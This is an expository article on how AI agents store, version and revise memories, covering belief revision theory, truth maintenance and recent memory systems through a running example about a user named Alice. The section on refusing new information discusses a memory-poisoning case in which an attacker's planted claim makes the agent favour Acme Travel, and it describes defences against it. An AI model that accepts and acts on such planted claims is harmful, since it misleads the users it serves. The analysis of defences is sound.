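Even if the dates in the graph are good, the agent may not use them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) argues that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories, so a question about day 17 might bring up whichever address best matches its wording. Retrieval can also lose exact wording. In the tests in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), Graphiti's search returned sentences that a language model had written from the messages, and these often left out details that a store of raw text would keep. Ding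 and colleagues describe Engram, a system closer to event sourcing. It first saves complete messages, then derives dated facts from them in the background, and it can answer queries as of a past date.

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has memory stores containing text files that the agent edits freely. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change also creates an immutable version. If the agent replaced "Lives in Lyon" with "Lives in Lille" on day 20, the store would keep both texts, each with its date and the session that wrote it. In Fowler's terms, the current files are the official record, and the versions exist for audits and recovery. To undo a change, a developer copies the text of an old version into the file. This creates another version, so the undo works like a compensating event.

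The versions record when the agent wrote something but not when it was true. They can show that the agent had Lyon recorded as Alice's home on day 17, but they show that she already lived in Lille by then only if the agent wrote the date of her move into the text.

The history is also temporary. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after it was written, and keeps a file's recent versions beyond that while the file exists. If the agent had deleted Alice's file on day 20 instead of editing it, the version from day 1 could be deleted after day 31. A developer who expects complaints months later has to export the versions before then.

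Developers can also remove content from the history on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, redaction is the only operation that can alter a version. It clears the text and the file's path, size and hash, but keeps the record of who made the change and when. For the door code, the agent would first remove 4471 from the current file, because developers can't redact the version in use. A developer would then redact each older version that contained the code. Session transcripts remain until someone deletes them separately.

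Lam and colleagues pair a changeable graph with an immutable log of raw observations in their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), a set of design principles they have not built or tested. They worry mainly that repeated summarising distorts facts, for example by turning "I like mild spicy food" into "loves very spicy food". SSGM would therefore check the graph against the log at regular intervals and correct the graph. If each update adds an error of at most ε, then T updates can add up to Tε. Correcting the graph every N updates would keep the error near Nε at most. Over 1,000 updates, a correction every 50 would lower the limit from 1,000ε to about 50ε.

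This result assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error. A language model would probably have to compare the graph with the log, and it could misread the forwarded menu again. SSGM also filters out memories that the agent hasn't retrieved for a long time, using the weight

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ),

where Δτ is the time since the last retrieval, η sets how fast the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory unused for 90 days has a weight of 0.05. An allergy that hasn't come up for three months could drop out of the agent's view while remaining true.

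Before adding an update ΔM to the graph, the software checks it against M_core, a set of protected facts, and rejects it if it contradicts them. If Alice's address is a protected fact, the check rejects E6, and the agent keeps looking for restaurants in Lyon even though the log contains her message about Lille. If the address is not protected, the formula adds Lille without removing Lyon, and the graph contains both until a later correction or the time filter removes one. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering could block a genuine change of address, and leave open how software should distinguish such a change from an error.

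## What does it take to give up a belief rationally?

Event sourcing lets developers choose the rule f that turns a log into beliefs. Belief revision theory narrows that choice by stating conditions that a rational change of belief should meet. Its dominant version, AGM, is named after its founders, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985) covers how to remove a statement from a theory and how to add one that contradicts the theory.

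AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows logically from its members. If Cn(A) stands for the logical consequences of a set A, then K = Cn(K). Such a belief set is infinite, so no agent could store it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted it as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually have in mind. AGM defines three operations on K:

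- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without adding a new belief.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and gives up whatever contradicts it.

All three change the current view and leave the log alone. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that after an agent learns p, its AGM belief set contains p but no sentence such as "it was informed that p". A log contains sentences of the second kind. It is still true that the agent wrote "Alice is vegetarian" on day 2, even though Alice eats meat, so the agent can give up the belief while the log keeps E2.

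### Choosing what to give up

Suppose the agent explicitly believes v, "Alice is vegetarian", and v → s, "if Alice is vegetarian, she avoids steakhouses". Together these imply s, "Alice avoids steakhouses". Then Alice asks for a table at a steakhouse, so the agent has to give up s.

It can't simply delete s, because s is not one of the two stored sentences. To find its options, it looks for the largest subsets of {v, v → s} that do not imply s. There are two:

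- {v}: Alice is vegetarian, but vegetarians may go to steakhouses.
- {v → s}: vegetarians avoid steakhouses, but Alice may not be vegetarian.

Logicians call these subsets remainders and write the collection of them as A ⊥ s, where A is the original set. Neither can grow, since adding the missing sentence would bring s back. An agent that kept only what both remainders share would keep nothing at all, although giving up one sentence is enough. AGM's solution is partial meet contraction, in which a selection function γ picks the best remainders and the agent keeps whatever those have in common:

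A ÷ s = ⋂ γ(A ⊥ s)

Logic doesn't determine γ. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, their usefulness in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains more than a single fact, so an agent should usually keep the law when the two conflict. By that standard, the agent here should keep the general statement v → s and give up v.

For belief sets, Gärdenfors and Makinson turned this ranking into an exact rule. When the agent contracts by s, it keeps a belief q if "s or q" is more entrenched than s. It therefore keeps v → s if v → s is more entrenched than s, and it keeps v if "s or v" is more entrenched than s. It can't keep both, because s is equivalent to the conjunction of v → s and "s or v", and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker part, so one of the two must be no more entrenched than s.

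However, usefulness is a poor guide to which beliefs an agent should keep. The agent consulted E2 for every restaurant it suggested, so ranking by usefulness would make E2 one of its most entrenched beliefs, even though its only support was a menu. Ranking by source works better here. If v comes from one reading of a forwarded menu, the agent should give it up, but if Alice had stated v herself, the conditional would be the weaker belief. AGM allows either ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, count this among the main obstacles to using the theory, because it requires a preference order but offers little guidance on how to get one from users or data. They add that computing AGM revisions exactly is infeasible for large collections of beliefs.

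### The AGM postulates

The postulates describe what any acceptable contraction or revision must achieve, whatever the ranking behind it.

| Postulate | Contraction | Revision | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | p ∈ K ∗ p | Contraction removes p, and revision accepts it. |
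| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Contraction adds nothing, and revision adds no more than expansion would. |
| Vacuity | if p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | if ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | The agent gives up nothing unless it has to. |
| Extensionality | if p ≡ q, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | if p ≡ q, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Logically equivalent wordings have the same effect. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | none | Adding p back restores every original belief. |
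| Consistency | none | if p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Revision does not introduce contradictions. |

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Two supplementary postulates for revision require that, if q is compatible with the agent's beliefs after it learns p, then adding q gives the same result as learning p and q at once. These postulates make the agent choose according to a single consistent ranking, but they allow any such ranking.

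Contraction and revision are linked by the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose an agent believes that Alice lives in Lyon and has only one home. These beliefs imply that she does not live in Lille. If the agent just added the belief that she lives in Lille, its beliefs would contradict each other, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Before adding it, the agent must give up the belief that she does not live in Lille, which means dropping either the belief that she lives in Lyon or the belief that she has only one home.

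An append-only log works in the opposite order, since E6 arrives while E1 is still there and the software resolves the conflict afterwards. The logician Sven Ove Hansson studied this order under the name external revision. External revision fails for belief sets because every contradictory belief set contains every sentence in the language, so nobody can tell which beliefs it started from. It does work for finite lists of sentences, which Hansson called belief bases.

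### Should a withdrawn belief come back?

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. Someone who loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in her pocket does seem to return to her earlier state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia also gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later reports that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires the reader to conclude that she had both a son and a daughter, which the report doesn't justify.

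The steakhouse example shows how this happens. Because the agent believed v, its belief set also contained s → v, "if Alice avoids steakhouses, she is vegetarian", which follows logically from v. When the agent gives up s by dropping v, it can keep s → v under AGM. Suppose the table was for a colleague, and Alice explains that she avoids steakhouses because they are too expensive. The agent adds s, combines it with s → v and concludes again that Alice is vegetarian, even though its only original evidence for this was the misread menu.

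A belief base avoids this result because it contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently. The agent derives its other beliefs from these and drops them when they lose their support. The base {v, v → s} does not contain s → v, which the agent derived from v and drops when it removes v. If the agent later adds s, its base becomes {v → s, s}, which does not imply that Alice is vegetarian.

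Agents that currently have the same beliefs can also have different bases. The bases {v, s} and {v, v → s} have the same logical consequences, but if both agents give up v, the first still believes that Alice avoids steakhouses and the second doesn't. Similarly, the restaurant suggestion in E3 outlived E2 because the software treated it as an independent statement.

Hansson replaced Recovery with a postulate called Relevance, which prevents needless losses more directly. If contracting a base A by p removes a sentence q, there must be a set A′, with A ÷ p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, that does not imply p but would if q were added. The agent may therefore discard q only if q helps to imply p. An agent that gives up a belief about Alice's diet has no reason to forget her address. For belief sets, Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for Recovery has won wide acceptance.

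The log raises a question that these theories don't cover: should E2 become active again if the agent later learns that Alice is vegetarian? Suppose she writes on day 40, "I've stopped eating meat." The agent believes again that she is vegetarian, but E2 should stay withdrawn. It dates from day 2 and rests on a misreading, so reviving it would make the agent claim that Alice had been vegetarian all along. The agent should base the belief on her new message, with its own date and source.

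The answer changes if the withdrawal was a mistake. Suppose Alice had been vegetarian from the start, and her complaint about meatless suggestions was about a guest's meal. The agent should then cancel E7, and E2 would count again from day 2. Software can tell the two cases apart because E7 names the entry it withdraws. A withdrawn entry should return when the reason for withdrawing it fails, but if its content is merely repeated, the agent should create a new entry.

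### Correcting a mistake and following a change

AGM treats belief change as a response to new information and does not explicitly represent time. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that this leaves out the distinction between what they called revision, which improves a description of a world that has stayed the same, and update, which adjusts the description because the world has changed.

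Suppose the agent knows that Alice has either a car or a rail pass, but not both, and doesn't know which. It then learns that she has a car. If she had the car all along, the agent should conclude that she has no rail pass. If she bought the car this morning, that conclusion would be a mistake. The agent should instead update each situation that was possible before the purchase. If Alice had only a car, nothing changes, and if she had only a rail pass, she now has both. The agent therefore still doesn't know whether she has a pass.

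The new sentence was consistent with everything the agent believed, so AGM's Vacuity postulate would have required the agent to keep "not both". Updates violate that postulate for a good reason.

E1 calls for an update and E2 for a correction. An agent that treated Alice's move as a correction would conclude that she already lived in Lille on day 10.

Storing valid times brings the two closer together. "Alice lived in Lyon on day 10" and "Alice lives in Lille on day 20" don't contradict each other. The agent only has to give up its assumption that she was still in Lyon on day 20. E8, in which she says she moved on day 15, corrects a belief about the days in between. But the software still has to work out which dates a message concerns. If the dates are unclear, as with "I eat meat", and the rest of the conversation doesn't clarify them, the agent should ask.

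### Why the order of messages matters

An agent that runs for months revises its beliefs many times, and the original AGM postulates barely limit how one revision affects the next. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed conditions for repeated revision in 1997. They argued that an agent must keep and revise a ranking of possible situations by plausibility as well as its list of beliefs, because the ranking determines what it will believe after the next surprise.

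Almeida and Casals describe several rules for changing the ranking. Conservative revision moves only the most plausible situations that fit the new message to the top and leaves the rest in order. Moderate revision puts every situation that fits the message above every one that doesn't, keeping the previous order within each group. Suppose the agent starts with no opinion and learns in separate messages that Alice lives in Lyon and that she is allergic to nuts. She then explains that she has never lived in Lyon. Working through the rankings gives these beliefs about the allergy:

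| Order of the messages | Conservative revision | Moderate revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, allergy, never Lyon | unknown | allergic |
| allergy, Lyon, never Lyon | allergic | allergic |

In the first row, conservative revision puts "Lyon and allergic" at the top when the allergy message arrives but leaves "elsewhere and allergic" ranked equally with "elsewhere and not allergic". Once Alice rules out Lyon, the agent has no preference between these two. It forgets the allergy because of the order of the two messages, even though the allergy has nothing to do with her address.

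Moderate revision can lose the allergy too if Alice mentions it together with her address. One of Darwiche and Pearl's conditions requires that if a second message contradicts the first, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had without the first. "I have never lived in Lyon" contradicts "I live in Lyon and I'm allergic to nuts", so an agent that treats the earlier statement as one unit discards both halves. Under moderate revision, extracting the address and the allergy as separate facts prevents this.

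Almeida and Casals also group revision methods by how much history they use. Most keep only enough information to guide the next change, not to undo earlier ones. An append-only log keeps the full history, so a developer can split the combined message, choose another rule and replay everything. But the last message in the log may not be the most recent evidence. If the agent reads an old email with a Lyon address for the first time on day 25, a rule that always prefers the newest entry would make the agent believe again that Alice lives in Lyon.

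### When an agent should refuse new information

AGM's Success postulate requires the agent to accept every new statement, including E5, the attacker's claim that Alice wants Acme Travel recommended first. Logicians have developed non-prioritised forms of revision, in which the agent may reject a new statement.

In semi-revision, the agent adds the new statement to its base and then restores consistency by giving up either that statement or some older beliefs, whichever matters less. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed, the agent never gives up certain core beliefs and rejects any statement that contradicts them. SSGM's check against protected facts works similarly. Neither method stops E5, because Alice never mentioned a favourite travel agency, so the attacker's claim contradicts nothing and the agent accepts it.

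Credibility-limited revision can reject a new sentence even if it contradicts none of the agent's beliefs. It defines a set C of credible sentences, revises the beliefs if the new sentence is in C, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. But whether a sentence is in C doesn't depend on who said it. If "Alice wants Acme Travel recommended first" is in C, the agent will believe it from anyone, and if it isn't, the agent won't believe it even from Alice. The software therefore has to test the sentence and its source together.

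The agent could also accept only part of what it receives, as in selective revision, where a function first reduces p to a weaker statement. After reading a web page, the agent might record only that the page recommends Acme Travel. This is strictly a statement about the source, not a weaker version of the attacker's claim, but it is the part the agent has good evidence for.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes Nous, a memory system that treats beliefs as probabilities. To defend against memory poisoning, Nous caps each update according to the source of the information. It mainly stores the change each observation made to the agent's beliefs, rather than the observation itself. This makes a belief's history easy to follow, but if the developers later lower their trust in a source, they would need the original observations to work out what the agent should have believed.

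### Must an agent remember its reasons?

Judging beliefs by their sources requires a record of those sources. AGM keeps no such record. Almeida and Casals note that a belief set treats derived beliefs like any others and has no internal way to mark where they came from. Truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s, store the reasons for each belief.

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people shouldn't try to keep track of all their reasons, because memory and attention are limited and storing the grounds for every conclusion would clutter the mind. People usually remember what they concluded and forget why, so if they had to abandon every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. Harman therefore held that people should give up a belief for lack of good reasons only if they positively believe their reasons for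 it were bad, not merely because they have forgotten them.

Storage limits software less than it limits people, and an agent can keep its reasons in a log without reading them. Harman's concern still applies to the context window, where a full history of every belief would leave too little room for the task. His concern supports leaving the reasons out of most prompts, but not deleting them from the log.

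Harman's own rule also works better with records. He discussed experiments in which people kept believing what they had concluded about their abilities from false test scores, even after the experimenters revealed that the scores were invented. He thought this could be reasonable if they no longer connected the belief with the scores. When Alice's agent learns that it misread the menu, it has a positive reason to reject anything based on that reading, but without lineage it has lost the connection and can't tell that E3 was based on it.

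The reasons recorded for a belief may not be the ones the model used. An entry can list the texts that were in the prompt when the model wrote it, but the model may have ignored some of them or relied on something it learned in training. The list shows which beliefs to re-examine, but it doesn't prove which are unfounded.

### Kumiho: AGM applied to agent memory

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, tries to show that a working memory system satisfies these postulates. The system, Kumiho, stores each subject as an item with a series of revisions that nobody can alter. Movable pointers called tags mark the revisions that count as current. For Alice's move, Kumiho would:

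1. create a revision containing "Lille" under the item for her home;
2. add a link showing that it supersedes the "Lyon" revision;
3. move the "current" tag from Lyon to Lille.

The agent's belief base is the content of all tagged revisions:

B(τ) = ⋃ φ(τ(t)), taken over all tags t,

where τ(t) is the revision that tag t points to and φ gives that revision's content. To contract a belief, Kumiho removes the tag or marks the item as deprecated, which hides it from normal searches. Kumiho also saves the history of the tags, so an investigator can look up what the agent believed on day 10. To look up where Alice really lived that day, the content itself would have to include valid times.

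Park deliberately rejects Recovery. If a revision contains A, B and C, contracting A removes the tag and all three beliefs with it. Learning A again creates a new revision that contains only A. To restore the old state, someone has to move the tag back to the old revision, and the tag history records that decision. This fits Alice's case, where a new message about her diet should not reactivate the misread menu.

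Park claims to prove the revision postulates from Success to Extensionality, as well as Relevance and Core-Retainment, a related postulate for belief bases. The supplementary postulates remain open because Kumiho has no single ranking of beliefs. Park suggests that preferences might be ranked by how recent they are, facts by their evidence, and inferences by the system's confidence in them.

The proofs use a deliberately simple logic. Its basic statements are triples of an item, a property and a value, such as (home, summary, "Lyon"), and no triple implies or contradicts another. This makes Consistency easy to prove, but it also makes "Lille" compatible with "Lyon", so Vacuity requires the agent to keep both. Kumiho drops Lyon, which is sensible but violates the postulate. Park acknowledges that the logic can't express a rule such as "at most one active preference per topic". If the agent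 files Lille under a new item called "residence", both addresses remain current and are still consistent in this logic.

The proof of Relevance also has a gap. Suppose one revision contains Alice's address and her nut allergy. Contracting the address also removes the allergy, although the allergy doesn't help imply where she lives. Relevance requires that restoring a removed belief would bring back the contracted one. Park concedes that this fails for beliefs like the allergy, and relies instead on the fact that the two were stored together. The problem disappears if each revision contains a single belief. Park offers this as an option, but by default Kumiho replaces whole revisions, and the agent must copy every unchanged belief into the new one.

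Park also ran 49 automated tests, covering the five revision postulates as well as Relevance and Core-Retainment. They included ten revisions of one item in quick succession, items with nearly identical names and long chains of dependencies. Kumiho passed all 49, which shows that it moves its tags as designed in those situations. The tests inspect the graph directly, so they don't measure whether an agent gives better answers, as Park acknowledges.

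In one example from the running system, the graph and the search results diverged. On 5 February a user's favourite colour was blue, and on 7 February the user changed it to black. Kumiho moved the tag correctly, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both revisions and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27 for black. The search filter that Park describes excludes deprecated items, but superseding a revision doesn't deprecate its item. Kumiho therefore relies on a prompt instruction to the model to prefer the newer memory.

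The model can also go wrong when the search succeeds. On LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark that tests whether an agent applies an earlier remark to a later conversation with different wording, Kumiho answered 374 of 401 questions correctly. The benchmark's creators measured accuracy in the mid-80% range when they repeated the test. For 21 of the 27 questions Kumiho missed in Park's test, the right memory was in the text the model received. One question mentioned indulging in new desserts, and the retrieved memory recorded that Joanna had given up sugar because it made her sluggish. The model acknowledged this and then made up a recipe for dairy-free ice cream.

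## What happens to conclusions drawn from a belief that is withdrawn?

On day 22 the agent withdraws E2, "Alice is vegetarian", but E3, "Suggest vegetarian restaurants in Lyon", remains in effect. To withdraw E3 as well, the agent needs lineage, a record of which entries each conclusion was drawn from. The truth maintenance systems of the 1970s kept a similar record for programs that made assumptions, drew conclusions from them and sometimes later found that an assumption was false.

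### A justification for every belief

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a component that records the reasons for a program's beliefs. The program draws conclusions and passes each one to the component with a justification, which lists the beliefs the conclusion came from and any beliefs that must be absent. The component labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds, and "out" otherwise. "Out" means that the program has no reason for the belief, not that the belief is false.

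Leaving Alice's move aside for a moment, the component would label her entries like this:

| Belief | Justification | Before E7 | After E7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, Alice lives in Lyon | her message | in | in |
| E2, Alice is vegetarian | the forwarded menu, provided nobody has withdrawn that reading | in | out |
| E3, suggest vegetarian restaurants in Lyon | E1 and E2 | in | out |

When E7 arrives, the justification for E2 fails. According to *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a summary of the algorithm, the component then temporarily clears the labels of E2 and every belief that depends on it. It looks for a valid, non-circular justification for each of these beliefs. It finds none for E2, and therefore none for E3. E1 doesn't depend on E2, so its label doesn't change.

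Clearing the labels first prevents beliefs from staying in only because they support each other. Suppose the agent had read E3, noted "Alice avoids meat", and listed that note as another reason for E2. If the component checked E2 while the note was still labeled in, both could stay in forever.

The component keeps the justifications of beliefs that are out, so E2 and E3 come back in without new reasoning if the agent later cancels E7.

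A conclusion can also have several justifications. Suppose Alice had mentioned on day 4 that she always goes to restaurants with a vegetarian friend. E3 would then rest on E1 and E2, and separately on E1 and the friend's diet. When E2 goes out, E3 should stay in, because the suggestion still suits them both. An agent that dropped everything it had derived from E2 might recommend a steakhouse instead. But once the agent learns that Alice has left Lyon, E3 goes out whatever her friend eats, because both justifications need E1.

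### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's labels describe only what the program believes now. The system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let L stand for "Alice lives in Lyon", M for "the menu shows what Alice eats" and F for "Alice eats out with a vegetarian friend".

| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| E1 | {L} |
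| E2 | {M} |
| E3 | {L, M} and {L, F} |

The software treats E3 as holding if the agent's current assumptions include every member of at least one of E3's sets. On day 10 the agent assumes L, M and F, which include both sets. If the agent drops only M, E3 still holds because {L, F} is still included. If it also drops L, neither set is included and E3 no longer holds.

Dropping an assumption doesn't change the labels, so an investigator can work out what followed from the day 10 assumptions while the agent uses today's. Doyle's component would have to relabel its beliefs to return to the day 10 assumptions.

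The labels also help locate mistakes. De Kleer had worked on a program that diagnosed electronic circuits by assuming every part worked. If a prediction disagreed with a measurement, the assumptions behind the prediction showed which parts might be faulty. Similarly, if Alice rejects a suggestion labelled {L, M}, the agent should re-examine her address and the menu.

However, DeCoste (1991) notes that the labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. A conclusion from ten premises, each with three independent reasons, could need 3^10 = 59,049 sets in its label.

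### Recording the reasons at the time

Both designs rely on a main program that supplies a justification with every conclusion. A language model just writes a sentence, so the software around it has to record the reasons when the model writes the entry, or guess them later.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a system that records the reasons for a conclusion when an agent draws it. Tether is for agents that publish software packages, models and datasets. Such an agent checks that an item is safe before publishing it, and stores the result to avoid repeating the check. In one simulated history, a library uses a model signed with a digital key, and the library, model and key all pass the check in session 1. In session 23 the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and in session 29 the user asks to publish the library. The warning mentions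 only the key and the request mentions only the library, so a search for the library returns the result from session 1, which was true when the agent stored it but is now out of date.

Tether adds one field to each result, listing the exact versions of the items it depends on. Whenever the agent reads its memory, the software follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and must check it again. Tether recomputes these withdrawals at each reading instead of storing them, much as event sourcing computes a current view. In a variant that did store them, the model maintaining the memory left more failed items marked as safe, and the agent published 2.0% of the items affected by a failure further up the chain, compared with 0.3% in Tether itself.

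The main test used 60 simulated histories and 720 publishing requests. Every memory system received the same conversations, and the agent was told to reuse what its memory had already established. The middle column below covers items that were unsafe because something they depended on had failed. A-Mem is a system that links related notes.

| Memory | Unsafe items published | Checks per item, all items |
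|---|---|---|
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| No memory, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Graphiti closes a fact when a newer one contradicts it, but "the key was revoked" doesn't contradict "the library passed". With Graphiti and A-Mem, the agent stayed fairly safe by rechecking most items. On a harder set of histories, when the researchers told the agent to trust its memory, it published 26% of the affected items with Graphiti, 37% with A-Mem, and 12% with Tether. A cruder rule, which distrusts every stored result after any failure, was as safe as Tether in the main test but needed 32% more checks.

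### Guessing the reasons later

Many memories have no recorded reasons. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a system that tries to recover these reasons from past conversations. It picks out pairs of memories that may be connected, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because" in a message. A language model then judges whether one memory would still hold if the other were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. Without the menu reading, E3 would no longer hold, so StateGraph would label the dependency strict. If the model were also given the note about the friend, it would label the dependency weak.

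When a premise fails, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent memory only if it can't find independent support. It marks a weakly dependent memory as uncertain if no other support remains.

The researchers tested this on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases they wrote, including 17 with memories that a system might wrongly withdraw. They scored systems with F1, which combines the share of affected memories a system finds with the share of its withdrawals that are right. StateGraph scored 79.5, compared with 49.8 for Mem0 and 64.3 for the researchers' version of CUPMem, a system that Chao and colleagues introduced with their STALE scenarios. StateGraph led CUPMem by 6.9 points on conclusions one step from the change and by 26.0 points on those three or more steps away.

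Without the check for independent support, the rate of wrong withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. An agent would make this mistake if it dropped E3, because the vegetarian friend is an independent reason to keep it.

These are early results. The researchers ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs they pooled. StateGraph's first step proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies, so the system never considered the rest. The same model also judges the links and the remaining support, so it may repeat its own errors.

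### What to do with the affected memories

After finding E3, the agent still has to decide what to do with it. Wang and colleagues present PACMI as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language, but replace "in" and "out" with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. When Alice moves, E1 becomes superseded. E3, which E1 supported, needs verification, and the decision to book a table on day 10, which used E3, becomes historical only. PACMI keeps all the text and uses the states to rank search results. A superseded memory ranks lower for questions about the present and higher for questions about the past.

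On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for an imitation of A-Mem. Most of this gain came from a separate step that detects questions with an outdated assumption, since accuracy fell to 83% without it. When the researchers turned off the cascade, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.0574). Each case had only six older memories and the model read five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the dependencies, and every case involved a change like Alice's move, not a misreading like E2.

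MemTX, described by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treats dependents according to their type.

| Dependent | What MemTX does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | revokes it permanently | E3 |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | hides it until the software can rebuild it from the remaining sources | "Vegetarian, lives in Lyon" |
| Reversible action | records that it needs undoing | a table booked for next week |
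| Irreversible action | records the effect as "leaked" | a dinner that has already taken place |

The researchers wrote 90 test cases. In 60 of them, a false, outdated or private memory could lead the agent to do something harmful, such as paying a wrong refund. The other 30 were legitimate tasks, so a system couldn't score well by blocking everything. They compared MemTX with their own versions of five published systems and with three variants that each added one MemTX feature. With four of five language models, MemTX succeeded in 81% to 96% of cases and the best alternative in 68% to 83%. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX scored 76% and the best alternative 78%, a statistical tie. In a separate test with 24 refund episodes, MemTX was the only system that caused no harm with any of the models.

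Removing the cascade, which withdraws the conclusions that depend on a withdrawn belief, lowered the result by about 11 percentage points. Removing the different treatment of those conclusions by type changed the result by at most one case, so withdrawing them mattered much more than sorting them by type.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, are more concerned with the order of the work. Their system, MemoRepair, withdraws everything that depends on the changed entry before it rebuilds anything, because otherwise the agent could act on E3 while the software was still rewriting Alice's profile. A rebuilt memory returns only if it passes its tests and every rebuilt memory it needs has returned too. Since rebuilding costs money, the software chooses what to rebuild by maximising

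Σ (w_i − λc_i) x_i, subject to x_i ≤ x_j whenever memory i needs memory j.

Here w_i is the value of rebuilding memory i, c_i is the cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The variable x_i is 1 if the software tries to rebuild the memory and 0 if it doesn't. The condition stops the software from rebuilding a monthly summary without the weekly summary it draws on. A standard graph algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

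Zhao and colleagues simulated deletions, corrections and changes to tools in two collections of agent histories. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected memories available to the agent. MemoRepair left none. Its design guarantees this result if the record of which memories were derived from which is complete.

Most withdrawn memories never returned. Even among those with a possible repair method, MemoRepair restored 22% to 45% in one collection and 5% to 33% in the other. MemoRepair skips some repairs to save money, but attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, so the main obstacle was that many memories could not be rebuilt from what remained.

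These systems would handle the example of the vegetarian friend differently. PACMI would mark E3 for verification even though the friend's diet still supports it. MemTX allows no active belief with a revoked source, so it would revoke E3, and the agent would have to write the suggestion again. MemoRepair would withdraw E3 but might rebuild it from E1 and the friend's diet. Only StateGraph is designed to keep E3 throughout.

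Yiqi Wang, Mingkai Zheng and Taotao Cai co-wrote the papers on PACMI, MemTX, Tether and StateGraph, so these results are not four independent confirmations that cascades work.

### Noticing a change and repairing the memory

StateChangeBench's main score measures whether a system withdraws the right memories, but not whether it writes correct replacements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the two steps separately in *MemShift*. They generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 invented people. A memory system had to keep 48 facts about each person up to date, six of which followed from the person's own definitions. For example, a person might define "important contacts" as anyone with whom they had at least a certain number of one-off meetings within a certain number of days.

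The share of changed facts that a memory gets right is

(1 − m)r + ma,

where m is the share of changes it fails to notice, r is its accuracy on the facts it noticed and worked out again, and a is its accuracy on the rest.

After some people changed their definitions, a memory system that never detected changes was correct on 7.5% of the changed values that depended on those definitions. Another system detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to work out the new values, but it was correct on only 6.7%. An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish these failures, although the second system failed only at working out the new values. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with exact calculations, all the recalculated values were correct.

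None of the four open-weight models tested worked out more than 25% of such values correctly, while exact calculation got at least 91% right. Facts that a model could read directly from a record were much easier. After ordinary changes to the records, Qwen3.5-9B got 89.1% of these facts right, compared with 90.7% for exact calculation.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 91.8% of the definition-based values right when it could read every relevant record, but computing a single value could take more than 44,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Having the model write a program for each definition and run it on the records took fewer tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, this method raised accuracy by 57 percentage points after ordinary changes, while exact calculation raised it by 83 points.

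In Alice's case, the agent can safely copy "Lille" into a new version of E3. If she defines her favourite restaurants as those she visited three times in the past two months, software should count the visits.

### Missing links and unnecessary links

A cascade that follows recorded links stops where a link is missing. When the simulated users mentioned dependencies well after the agent had checked the items, Tether recorded 65.8% of the links and the agent wrongly published 22.1% of the affected items. Across all the tests with separately stated dependencies, the agent published 40 of the 81 affected items whose chains were missing a link, but only 1 of the 370 whose chains were complete.

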